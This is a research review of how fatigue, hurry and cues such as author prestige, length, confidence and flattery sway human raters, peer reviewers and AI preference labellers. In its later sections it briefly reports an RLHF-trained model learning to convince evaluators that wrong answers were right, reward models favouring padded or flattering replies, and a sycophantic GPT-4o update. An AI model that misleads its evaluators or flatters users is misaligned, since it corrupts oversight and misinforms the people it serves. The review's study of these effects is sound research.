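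An earlier study, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), did find an effect in about 4,000 calls to a Scottish helpline. The odds that a nurse would send the caller to another health professional that day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. The number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference. Neither study found a clear effect of a long shift, but their results on breaks differ. The Swedish result is more convincing because the researchers committed to their analysis in advance, though the Scottish effect could be real and specific to that helpline.

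The Swedish study can't show whether tired nurses rated less accurately, because nobody knew the correct rating for each call. If tired nurses had overrated some callers and underrated others, the average would have stayed the same. The test of usual ratings wouldn't reliably catch these mistakes either, because scattered mistakes move nurses away from their usual rating, while mental shortcuts move them towards it. Nurses also had software to guide their questions, and the researchers never asked how tired they felt. A rater doing 70 short tasks in a row without such software might react differently.

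### What peer review research has not tested

None of the peer review studies described so far isolates fatigue, and people often say "reviewer fatigue" when they mean load. The closest evidence comes from a company's research panel and from scholarship interviews, and the two conflict on whether sequence effects grow over time.

A conference could run part of the missing test by giving each reviewer a random order in which to read their papers. But someone with five papers and several weeks can stop whenever they feel tired, so fatigue may rarely build up. Grant panels that score applications all day are a better setting for this test. A funding agency could randomise the order and check whether applications scored late in the day received lower scores, or scores that differed more from the reviews members wrote before the meeting. Those earlier reviews would help to distinguish the effect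 of a tired panel from that of a weak set of applications.

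## How do paid raters' labels change over a session, a day and a campaign?

Paid raters tend to work faster as a session goes on, and their labels become less varied. The same person may also score differently at 3 a.m. and at 2 p.m. These changes are small compared with the differences between raters. Few studies have checked whether later labels are less accurate.

### Search raters at Microsoft

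The largest study, *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), is about search results and predates ChatGPT. It analysed several hundred thousand labels that Microsoft had collected while running its search engine, Bing. Raters saw a query and a web page, and graded the page on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers converted these grades to a scale from 0 to 100.

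These raters had better conditions than many people who label AI outputs. They read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test before starting, and auditors kept checking their scores. They earned an hourly wage, so they gained little by rushing. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among raters with less training and more reason to hurry.

The researchers counted labels as one session if the rater never paused for more than an hour. Scores rose by 1.09 points for each hour of a session. Neighbouring grades are 25 points apart, so the hourly rise is equivalent to one label in 23 moving up a grade. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

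Thomas and colleagues think tiredness is the most likely cause. Raters had to check a page's expertise, its fit with the user's location and other qualities, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume the page is fine. The researchers doubt that raters were just getting more skilled, because scores became more uniform as raters sped up. But practice could explain both changes if raters settle into the scale and use its extremes less. People labelling tweets in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) sped up over roughly the first 25 tweets, which is probably too early for tiredness to be the reason.

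The speed-up at Bing can't have been steady either. Scores rose by 0.013 points per label, or 1.09 points per hour, which implies about 84 labels an hour, or 43 seconds each. If every label took 0.16 seconds less than the last, raters would need no time at all after about 270 labels. The speed-up must level off at some point, as a learning curve does, but the effect of tiredness could level off too.

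The session analysis had no known correct scores to compare against, so it can't show whether scores given late in a session were less accurate. It also adjusted for differences between raters but not for differences between one person's sessions. If people in a good mood worked longer and gave higher scores, late scores would be higher on average even if nobody's scoring changed during a session.

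### Day and night

Time of day had a larger effect than an hour of work. Hourly average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher in the morning and early afternoon. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for who was working at each hour. They suggest mood may explain it, since people are generally more cheerful by day. Someone working at 3 a.m. may also be short of sleep, which is different from being tired by the labelling.

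A gap of 6.5 points matters to a search company because a better ranking algorithm usually improves scores by a few points at most. If raters scored the old algorithm before dawn and the new one at lunchtime, the new one could look better just because of the time of day. Something similar may have happened in April 2021, when one of Bing's quality measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points, fell by about 1.5 almost overnight. The drop came mostly from raters in a few countries and disappeared when Microsoft collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect that a religious festival had left some raters tired or hungry, but they couldn't confirm it.

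How scores changed during a session also depended on the time of day. They rose most steeply in sessions around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but at night they fell the longer a rater worked. Thomas and colleagues describe the rise at 8 a.m. as "23 times higher" but don't give the baseline. It can't be the average of 1.09 points an hour, because scores would then rise by 25 points an hour. The fall at night doesn't fit well with the idea that tiredness simply makes people generous, and it means that a company couldn't correct for tiredness by subtracting a fixed amount for every hour worked.

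These effects are all small compared with the differences between raters. Adjusted for time in the session, raters' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, and the middle half spanned 13 points. A rater drifting by 1.09 points an hour would take about 12 hours to move 13 points.

### First labels, familiar sites and the left-hand side

A rater's first label in a session made matching labels more likely later, an effect Thomas and colleagues call anchoring. If the first label was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". If it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". The match with the first label faded over about ten labels, so it probably wasn't caused by some sessions containing better pages.

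In the scholarship interviews, however, a strong candidate made the next one look weaker. An earlier search experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite found a similar effect. Raters gave documents lower scores after seeing 20 high-quality ones than after seeing 20 poor ones. One possible reason is that people notice a contrast when the difference is obvious and otherwise stay close to their last judgment.

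Raters also scored a website about half a point higher each time they saw it again. They favoured the page on the left, too. In one test, 1,000 untrained raters compared a normal page of search results with an identical page on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters, who gave more than 50,000 preferences between ordinary pages, being on the left raised a page's share by about 2%. This figure seems to be relative, since the reported test statistic fits a split of about 50.5% to 49.5% if there were no ties.

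In an analysis of more than 300 million small tasks, raters who did more kinds of task in a day were slightly less accurate. Their accuracy on gold items, which have known answers, fell by 0.3% for each additional kind of task. Thomas and colleagues don't claim that switching caused the errors, since raters may switch because they are doing badly, or make mistakes because a task is new to them.

Like the contrast effect in the interviews, many of these effects should matter less when a rater chooses between two replies, because they raise or lower both replies' scores. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to each effect, which the Bing study didn't do.

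| Effect at Bing | Size | Would it change a choice between two replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Time in session | +1.09 points per hour | Mostly not, if both replies gain equally |
| Time of day | −3.79 to +2.71 points | Mostly not |
| Day of week | −1.02 to +1.22 points, varying by country | Mostly not |
| Differences between raters | 13 points across the middle half | Mostly not, if they differ only in harshness |
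| Familiar website | +0.5 points per encounter | Possibly, if one reply feels more familiar |
| Left-hand position | About 2% for experienced raters | Yes, but random placement balances it |
| Several kinds of task in a day | −0.3% accuracy for each | Yes, if switching causes the errors |

The effects of lost attention would not cancel out. A rater who stops noticing the difference between two replies will choose at random or pick whichever is easier to justify or click.

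### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed a labelling project over about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The university paid them by the hour. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets, and the software recorded the time of every label.

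Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The real decline may be larger, because the researchers calculated kappa as if chance would spread labels evenly over all five categories, when the students hardly used two of them. Estimating chance agreement from the overall mix of final labels would instead give a fall from about 0.90 to 0.48.

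The students also gave longer runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of working on autopilot. But run length also depends on how common each label is. If a label with share $p_i$ turns up at random, the average run is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

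For the final mix of 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, this gives an average run of 1.6. A careful student whose batch was 60% neutral, 32% negative and 8% positive would average 1.9. The longer runs could therefore come from a different mix of tweets, and the researchers didn't adjust for that.

Working faster wasn't associated with more disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped. Students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the rest. These timings don't rule out careless rushing as a cause, because difficult tweets take longer and also cause disagreement, which could hide the effect of rushing.

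### Were the students working together?

Abdulmumin and colleagues' main finding is that students agreed most when they labelled a tweet at nearly the same time.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that students who work at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in the same way. The timestamps fit better with students going through the tweets together. Suppose three people start at the same moment but work independently, and the slowest takes one second longer per tweet than the fastest. They are a minute apart after 60 tweets and more than eight minutes apart by the end of a batch. Many tweets should then fall into the 1–60 minute group, but only 120 did, compared with 901 in the group under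 a minute.

Shared energy levels also don't seem to explain the size of the jump, because they wouldn't vanish after one minute and then stay the same for a day. A kappa of 0.98 means that two students gave the same label about 98% of the time, in a task where the researchers consider the line between negative and neutral ambiguous. The paper describes the work as independent, and students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they could still have talked.

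Batch number is another problem, because the average gap between a tweet's first and last labels was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Tweets with short gaps therefore came disproportionately from early batches, when training was recent and exams were far away. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that academic deadlines made students spread out their work. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would remove part of this problem.

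If the students did work together at first, the fall in kappa may have little to do with fatigue. Working together would have inflated agreement in the early batches, while the later batches would show how often the students agreed when they worked alone. The researchers mainly recommend having everyone finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the same items in a shared session. Shared sessions would probably raise kappa, but three people who settle hard cases together provide less independent information than they would if they worked separately.

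### Experiments with shifts and sessions

The best evidence that long hours reduce accuracy comes from language testing. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 people who scored recorded answers to the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test, under four schedules with different shift and continuous session lengths. Because 5,446 of the recordings had known correct scores, the study could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

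Accuracy was high overall, but scorers with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours in three two-hour sessions, so a long day may do little harm if it includes proper breaks. These scorers rated single recordings, though, while preference raters compare two texts.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that the quality of preference labels declined with each hour of work, but the evidence is weak. Du divided 15 professional raters into three groups of five. One group chose between two outputs, another rated them on a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each output. "Quality degradation" was 0.08 per hour for simple choices, 0.06 for the scale and 0.03 for the sliders. Du doesn't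 define the quality measure or give margins of error. If it resembles the simple-choice group's agreement score of 0.67, a steady loss of 0.08 an hour would bring it to zero in a little over eight hours.

Other figures for fatigue are assumptions. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated tired annotators by making their performance 2% or 4% worse, so those figures don't show how much fatigue affects real people.

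What looks like a gradual change in labels can also be a jump between one day and the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. One person's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each of two batches, labelled on different days, but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for the most recent papers. Over the whole project, that jump could look like growing irritation or tiredness. When shown some examples again without being told, the two people gave the same label 76% and 84% of the time.

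Long answers may tire raters before long hours do. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), raters compared answers to coding questions on seven criteria, from the point of view of an imagined user. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming long answers and relying on rules of thumb. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% on personalised ones, which tended to produce longer answers. Both percentages varied greatly between pairs of raters. Length is also only one possible cause of the lower agreement, because personalised prompts asked raters to adopt someone else's preferences.

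### Timers, waiting and chatbots

Many AI raters work under conditions that would make such problems worse. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, more than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. A trade union helped run the survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer.

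A Guardian article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* describes a rater working on Google's Gemini models whose time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate replies of about 500 words each. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so the shorter limit mainly reduces the time for fact-checking. An earlier Bloomberg report, quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, found deadlines as short as three minutes for checking answers. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* includes Google's reply that ratings help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements of its models more than the models themselves.

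Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a platform that measured his performance partly by his speed and gave his task to someone else if he went over the expected time. When he had managed staff himself, he told them to check their work two or three times, and he called strict time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". Such pressures motivate the hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that changes in a rater's state shift labels systematically.

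A rater who is short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the task. Cox reported that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for this, but nobody knows how common it is in preference labelling. The best figures are for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected such answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

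Chatbot use is probably harder to spot in preference labels than in written answers. Most of the researchers who noticed it relied on a typical AI writing style, which can't show up in a click. Unusually fast work was an equally common clue, but it could also mean that the person was careless or practised. Chatbot use could also hide tiredness. Language models agree with each other more often than people do, so if tired raters start copying chatbots' answers, agreement between raters may rise even though they have stopped reading.

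### Which signs of fatigue recur?

| Possible sign | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work | Bing raters; Setswana students | Practice |
| Less varied labels | Bing raters; two of three Setswana students | Settling into the scale; a different mix of items |
| Scores that drift in one direction | Bing raters during the day | Reversed at night; flat within batches in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* |
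| Lower agreement | Setswana students | They may have stopped working together |
| More errors on items with known answers | TOEFL scorers with longer shifts or sessions | Possible differences between the groups of scorers |

The clearest recurring changes are that raters work faster and vary their labels less, but speed is a poor guide to quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one person compared pairs of stories much faster than the others, with a median of 108 seconds per pair. Leaving that person out changed overall win rates by at most 1.9 percentage points. The researchers kept the labels, partly because the person was a professional reader. By contrast, in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), a study of spoken-language tests, the most accurate scorers took longer to decide than the least accurate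 ones. The most accurate scorers also looked at example answers more often, which may explain both their accuracy and their slower pace.

Comparing a rater's speed with their own earlier speed is more informative than comparing it with other people's, but a platform would still need gold items throughout the session to tell practice from fatigue. If a rater speeds up and still gets the gold items right, practice is the likelier explanation. Platforms that already mix gold items into the work could check this in their existing records.

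## Which cues other than quality sway reviewers and raters?

Reviewers rate the same paper much higher when it carries a famous author's name, and people rate the same review higher when it is padded with useless text. Raters of AI outputs also respond to length, confidence and flattery. Tired or hurried judges would plausibly rely on these cues more, because they can notice them without checking quality. But experiments on peer review and preference labels have usually varied only the cue, not the judge's time or tiredness.

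*Prestige over merit* (2025) distinguishes hierarchical bias, in which reviewers as a group favour high-status authors, from homophilic bias, in which they favour people like themselves. Recruiting reviewers from varied backgrounds can dilute homophilic bias, but it can't remove a preference for high-status authors that all the reviewers share.

### Famous authors

Okike and colleagues sent reviewers at an orthopaedics journal a fake manuscript with five subtle errors. Some reviewers saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and others saw no names. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). Only 119 reviewers took part, so the true gap could be from about 4 to 33 percentage points.

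The names didn't seem to make reviewers less thorough, since both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that reviewers who saw the names gave ratings about one point higher on a ten-point scale. He also noted that several trials from 1998 had found no such bias. His experiment had no version with unknown authors, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from fame and how much from seeing any names at all.

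*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) included that comparison. The study used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Reviewers didn't know who had written the paper when they agreed to review it. They then received a manuscript showing only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
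|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers couldn't look up the authors, because the paper had not appeared online. Smith's name raised ratings on all six questions about the manuscript, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate. It affected experienced reviewers about as much as others.

If Nobel laureates usually write better papers, an author's name is evidence of quality to someone who knows nothing else about the paper. But these reviewers had the whole paper to judge, and the name still changed the rejection rate by more than 40 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller for most papers, because few pairs of authors differ as much in fame as Smith, who had about 54,000 citations, and Inoua, who had 42.

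An author's name also affects whether researchers agree to review. Among those who replied to the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw it on the manuscript, which offset part of his disadvantage.

### Prestige among ordinary papers

Prestige effects are smaller and less consistent in studies of ordinary submissions. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers went to reviewers who could see the authors' names and others who couldn't, usually two of each.

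The researchers measured quality by the scores from reviewers who couldn't see names. Among papers of similar measured quality, reviewers who could see names had 1.63 times the odds of giving a positive review if an author was famous, 1.58 times if an author came from a top university, and 2.10 times if one came from a top company. For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive review, these multipliers would raise the chance to about 41%, 40% and 47%. The effect of having a female author was negative but not statistically significant.

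With this method, a real difference in quality can look like bias, a problem that *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines. Suppose papers from top companies really are one point better on average. The scores of two reviewers who couldn't see authors' names correlated at 0.38, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their average has a reliability of about 0.55. Adjusting for that average would remove only about 55% of the real difference. The other 45% would look like bias even if reviewers ignored the names.

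Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see authors' names favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in their interest in the papers they received. The experiment is good evidence that names matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Prestige may matter even when a conference hides authors' names. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 ICLR papers with average scores close to the acceptance threshold, where area chairs had to use their own judgment. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors were identifiable from a public preprint and 0.2 points for the rest.

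Area chairs may have noticed real strengths that the scores missed. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues looked at what happened to the papers later. If area chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have done better than other accepted papers, and their rejected papers better than other rejected papers.

The researchers ran 27 tests covering prestige, country and gender, using outcomes such as citations, novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no sign of a higher standard. This doesn't rule out that area chairs used names in their decisions. If prestige accurately predicts quality and area chairs use it that way, borderline papers from both groups will do equally well later. Hiding names is meant to stop area chairs from relying on prestige, whether or not it is accurate.

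The largest experiment found that an author's university and country had almost no effect on ratings. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract, changing only the author's university and country. Any average effect was probably between −0.10 and 0.11 standard deviations. The result was similar among participants who passed a check on whether they had noticed the affiliation, so it wasn't due to people overlooking it.

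Nielsen and colleagues point out that their participants were answering a survey with no real consequences, and that three of five earlier experiments had also found small or inconsistent effects. The two exceptions were Tomkins's experiment and *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006), which covers a heart research meeting that began hiding authors' names partway through a five-year period. US authors and prestigious institutions had a larger advantage while names were visible, but other things may also have changed over those years.

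One explanation for most of these results is that reviewers can learn little about a particular paper from its author's university or country, whereas a famous author's name comes with a reputation for specific work. Huber and colleagues kept the university the same, changed only the person, and found by far the largest effect.

### Do reviewers undervalue certain topics?

Between 2011 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists for its main research grant and 17.7% of those from white scientists. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, investigated whether topic choice explained part of this gap. They used software to sort 157,549 applications into 150 topics by their wording.

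Hoppe and colleagues found that topic choice accounted for over 20% of the funding gap, after adjusting for other factors, including applicants' past achievements. Black scientists more often proposed research on health disparities and on interventions with patients. More than a third of their applications fell into eight topics, six of which had award rates well below average. Across all topics, award rates ranged from 7.5% to 28.7%.

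Two years later, an NIH team led by one of Hoppe's co-authors disputed the suggestion that reviewers might undervalue these topics. In *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) pointed out that NIH assigns each application to one of 24 institutes and centres, which have different budgets and fund different shares of the applications they receive. Among first-time applications, the award rate was 15.5% at the National Eye Institute and 6.2% at the institute for minority health.

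Lauer and colleagues compared the 15 topics that accounted for half of Black scientists' applications with all other topics. Reviewers treated the two groups almost identically, selecting 47.2% of applications on the 15 topics and 45.8% of the others for discussion. The median scores were 40 and 39 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. Yet NIH funded 8.2% of applications on the 15 topics and 8.8% of the others. Once the researchers accounted for each institute's award rate, topic no longer predicted funding.

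The lower award rates for these topics therefore seem to come mainly from how NIH divides its money, which still reflects somebody's priorities, and not from reviewers' tastes. In the team's model, a first-time application had a 6.1% chance of funding if the applicant was Black and 8.7% otherwise. Accounting for institutes' award rates shrank the estimated effect of race by only 14%, so most of the racial gap remains unexplained.

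Some of the remaining gap arises in the reviews themselves. Hoppe and colleagues found that reviewers discussed applications from Black scientists about three-quarters as often as those from white scientists. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, found that reviewers' scores on separate criteria completely account for the racial gap in overall scores. The gap was therefore already in the separate scores before reviewers combined them, but this finding doesn't show whether those scores were fair.

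A similar mistake is easy to make with preference labels. If the best models also write the longest replies, raters who care only about quality will still tend to choose longer ones. To measure a bias towards length, researchers have to change the length without changing the quality.

### Earlier rejections and first scores

Knowing that a paper was previously rejected can also lower a reviewer's score. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2021), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, to review 19 computer science papers. They told some of the reviewers that a similar conference had already rejected the paper. Those reviewers scored it on average 0.78 points lower than the others did on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.30).

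A previous rejection is some evidence of a paper's quality. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each committee was less likely than usual to accept a paper that the other had rejected. But a reviewer who has read the paper already knows much of what they could learn from the rejection, and authors often revise a paper before resubmitting it. The trial didn't include experienced reviewers, who may know better how unreliable a single rejection is. Raters might react in a similar way if they can see that a colleague has already marked a reply as poor.

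Reviewers could also stick too closely to their own first score, a form of anchoring. Authors often complain that reviewers ignore their replies, and at NeurIPS 2016 fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after authors responded. But this doesn't prove anchoring, because many replies may be unconvincing.

In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores, using 108 researchers and a fake paper. One group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method produced a clear improvement. The other group saw the animation frozen on a frame that showed almost no improvement. After the second group had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them change their scores.

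The frozen graph lowered scores at first, most clearly for the paper's evaluation of its method. After the correction, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. If we pick one person from each group at random, the person who had seen the correct graph from the start had a 59% chance of giving the higher overall score before the correction and a 50% chance after it, counting ties as half.

The trial was too small to rule out some anchoring. With about 54 people in each group, the margin of error around that 50% would be roughly 11 percentage points, which is more than the original 9-point difference. The correction was also unusually easy to accept, because reviewers could blame a broken graph, whereas an author's reply often asks them to admit they misunderstood something. Liu and colleagues studied changes to the score of one item, so their result doesn't conflict with the Bing data,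 in which a rater's first label influenced the labels of later items.

### Padding a review with useless text

The closest link between peer review and preference labels comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people judged reviews instead of papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without making them more useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

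The researchers randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. None of them had handled the paper being reviewed. The padded versions scored an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. The full data from the conference suggest that the real quality of reviews varied with a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. The useless text therefore raised scores by nearly three-quarters of that standard deviation.

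Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should (0.83 points on a five-point scale) and the smallest on ratings of whether the reviewer understood the paper (0.25 points). A likely reason is that a long review looks complete at a glance, while people have to read it to judge the reviewer's understanding. The effect on overall scores was 0.39 points among meta-reviewers and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers, but there were too few meta-reviewers to tell whether experience helped.

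The participants were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, so they may have made less effort than usual. Each person also saw only one version. A rater who sees a short reply beside a padded one may more easily notice that the extra text adds nothing.

### Length and formatting in preference labels

A random score for a padded review is higher than a random score for its original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.58. Votes on Chatbot Arena show a smaller effect of length. In *Does style matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model used to rank the site's language models. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 0.249 higher, enough to win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal reply.

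Formatting mattered much less than length. When the model controlled for length, the coefficient for lists was only 0.031, enough to raise a reply's share of votes from 50% to about 51%, and those for headers and bold text were even smaller. Without that control, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large, so much of their apparent appeal was due to replies with lists tending to be longer.

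These figures can't show how much of the effect of length is bias, because a longer reply may answer the question better. The padding experiment avoids this problem, but it used reviews rather than chatbot replies.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers rewrote model replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with people in about 40%. Across the five features, human preferences correlated weakly and negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's preferences correlated positively with it (0.36).

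This suggests that people can resist these cues when the exaggeration is obvious, even though reward models trained on their choices often don't. It doesn't show that people resist subtler versions.

### Confidence and flattery

A confident tone can hide factual mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those more careful annotators found. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors more when the text was assertive. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that a model trained with RLHF became better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right.

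Assertiveness is harder to separate from quality than padding is, because a reader may reasonably prefer a clear answer to a hesitant one if both are correct. But raters notice a confident tone without effort, so it can sway those who don't do the work of checking the facts.

How much flattery sways raters seems to depend on who is judging. At NeurIPS, Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They compared positive and negative reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and which other people considered about equally good. Authors scored the positive reviews 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale, about two and a half times the effect of padding. Ratings by people who hadn't written the paper weren't strongly linked to how positive the review was.

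Raters are sometimes in the same position as those authors. In Anthropic's public dataset, crowdworkers chose between replies in their own conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed about 15,000 of these comparisons and found that whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply the person chose. Contractors who read a stranger's conversation, as on Project Lily, should have less reason to reward flattery, though they may still favour replies that match their own opinions.

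OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits this pattern. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but trials with users had looked positive.

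Two experiments from the same year show that the effect isn't limited to one model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 1,604 people read or received advice about personal conflicts, and some discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated advice that took the user's side as higher in quality and trusted it more, even though it made them less willing to repair the relationship.

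### Do tired or hurried judges rely on cues more?

The idea seems plausible because checking a proof or a fact takes longer than noticing a name or a long reply. But a tired rater could change in several ways, not all of which create a shared bias. Suppose one reply is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and being longer is worth 0.5. The table shows how often a rater would choose the better reply.

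| State of the rater | Better reply is longer | Better reply is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 82% | 62% |
| Notices quality half as well | 73% | 50% |
| Gives length twice as much weight | 88% | 50% |
| Responds half as strongly to both | 68% | 56% |

A rater who notices quality half as well makes more mistakes in favour of long replies, even though length influences them no more than before. A rater who responds less to everything also makes more mistakes, but length matters no more relative to quality, so much of the added error is random and can be reduced by averaging. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need both pairs in which the better reply is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

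The best experimental support for the idea that hurried raters rely more on such cues comes from outside peer review and AI. In *The freezing and unfreezing of lay-inferences* (1983), Kruglanski and Freund had people in Israel grade an essay attributed to a pupil from either a higher-status or a lower-status ethnic group, and varied the time pressure. The pupil's supposed ethnic group affected grades more when graders were short of time, and less when they expected others to evaluate their judgment. In related experiments, time pressure also strengthened anchoring and the influence of first impressions.

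Raters often work to a timer and don't have to justify their choices, so both findings would be worrying if they applied to rating AI outputs. But ethnic stereotypes may affect judgment differently from length or tone, and the experiments are more than forty years old. They also tested time pressure, not fatigue.

Some peer review results suggest that cues other than quality can sway reviewers even when they aren't hurried. Huber and colleagues' reviewers wrote full reports, yet a famous name had a very large effect on them. The results stayed much the same when the researchers left out the 5% of reports submitted fastest and the 5% submitted slowest. That is only a weak test, because a reviewer who submits a report after three weeks may have spent an hour on it. Nielsen and colleagues' participants had a much lighter task, with only an abstract to read, but they hardly responded to the university's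 status. The strength of the cue seems to have mattered more than the depth of the task, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

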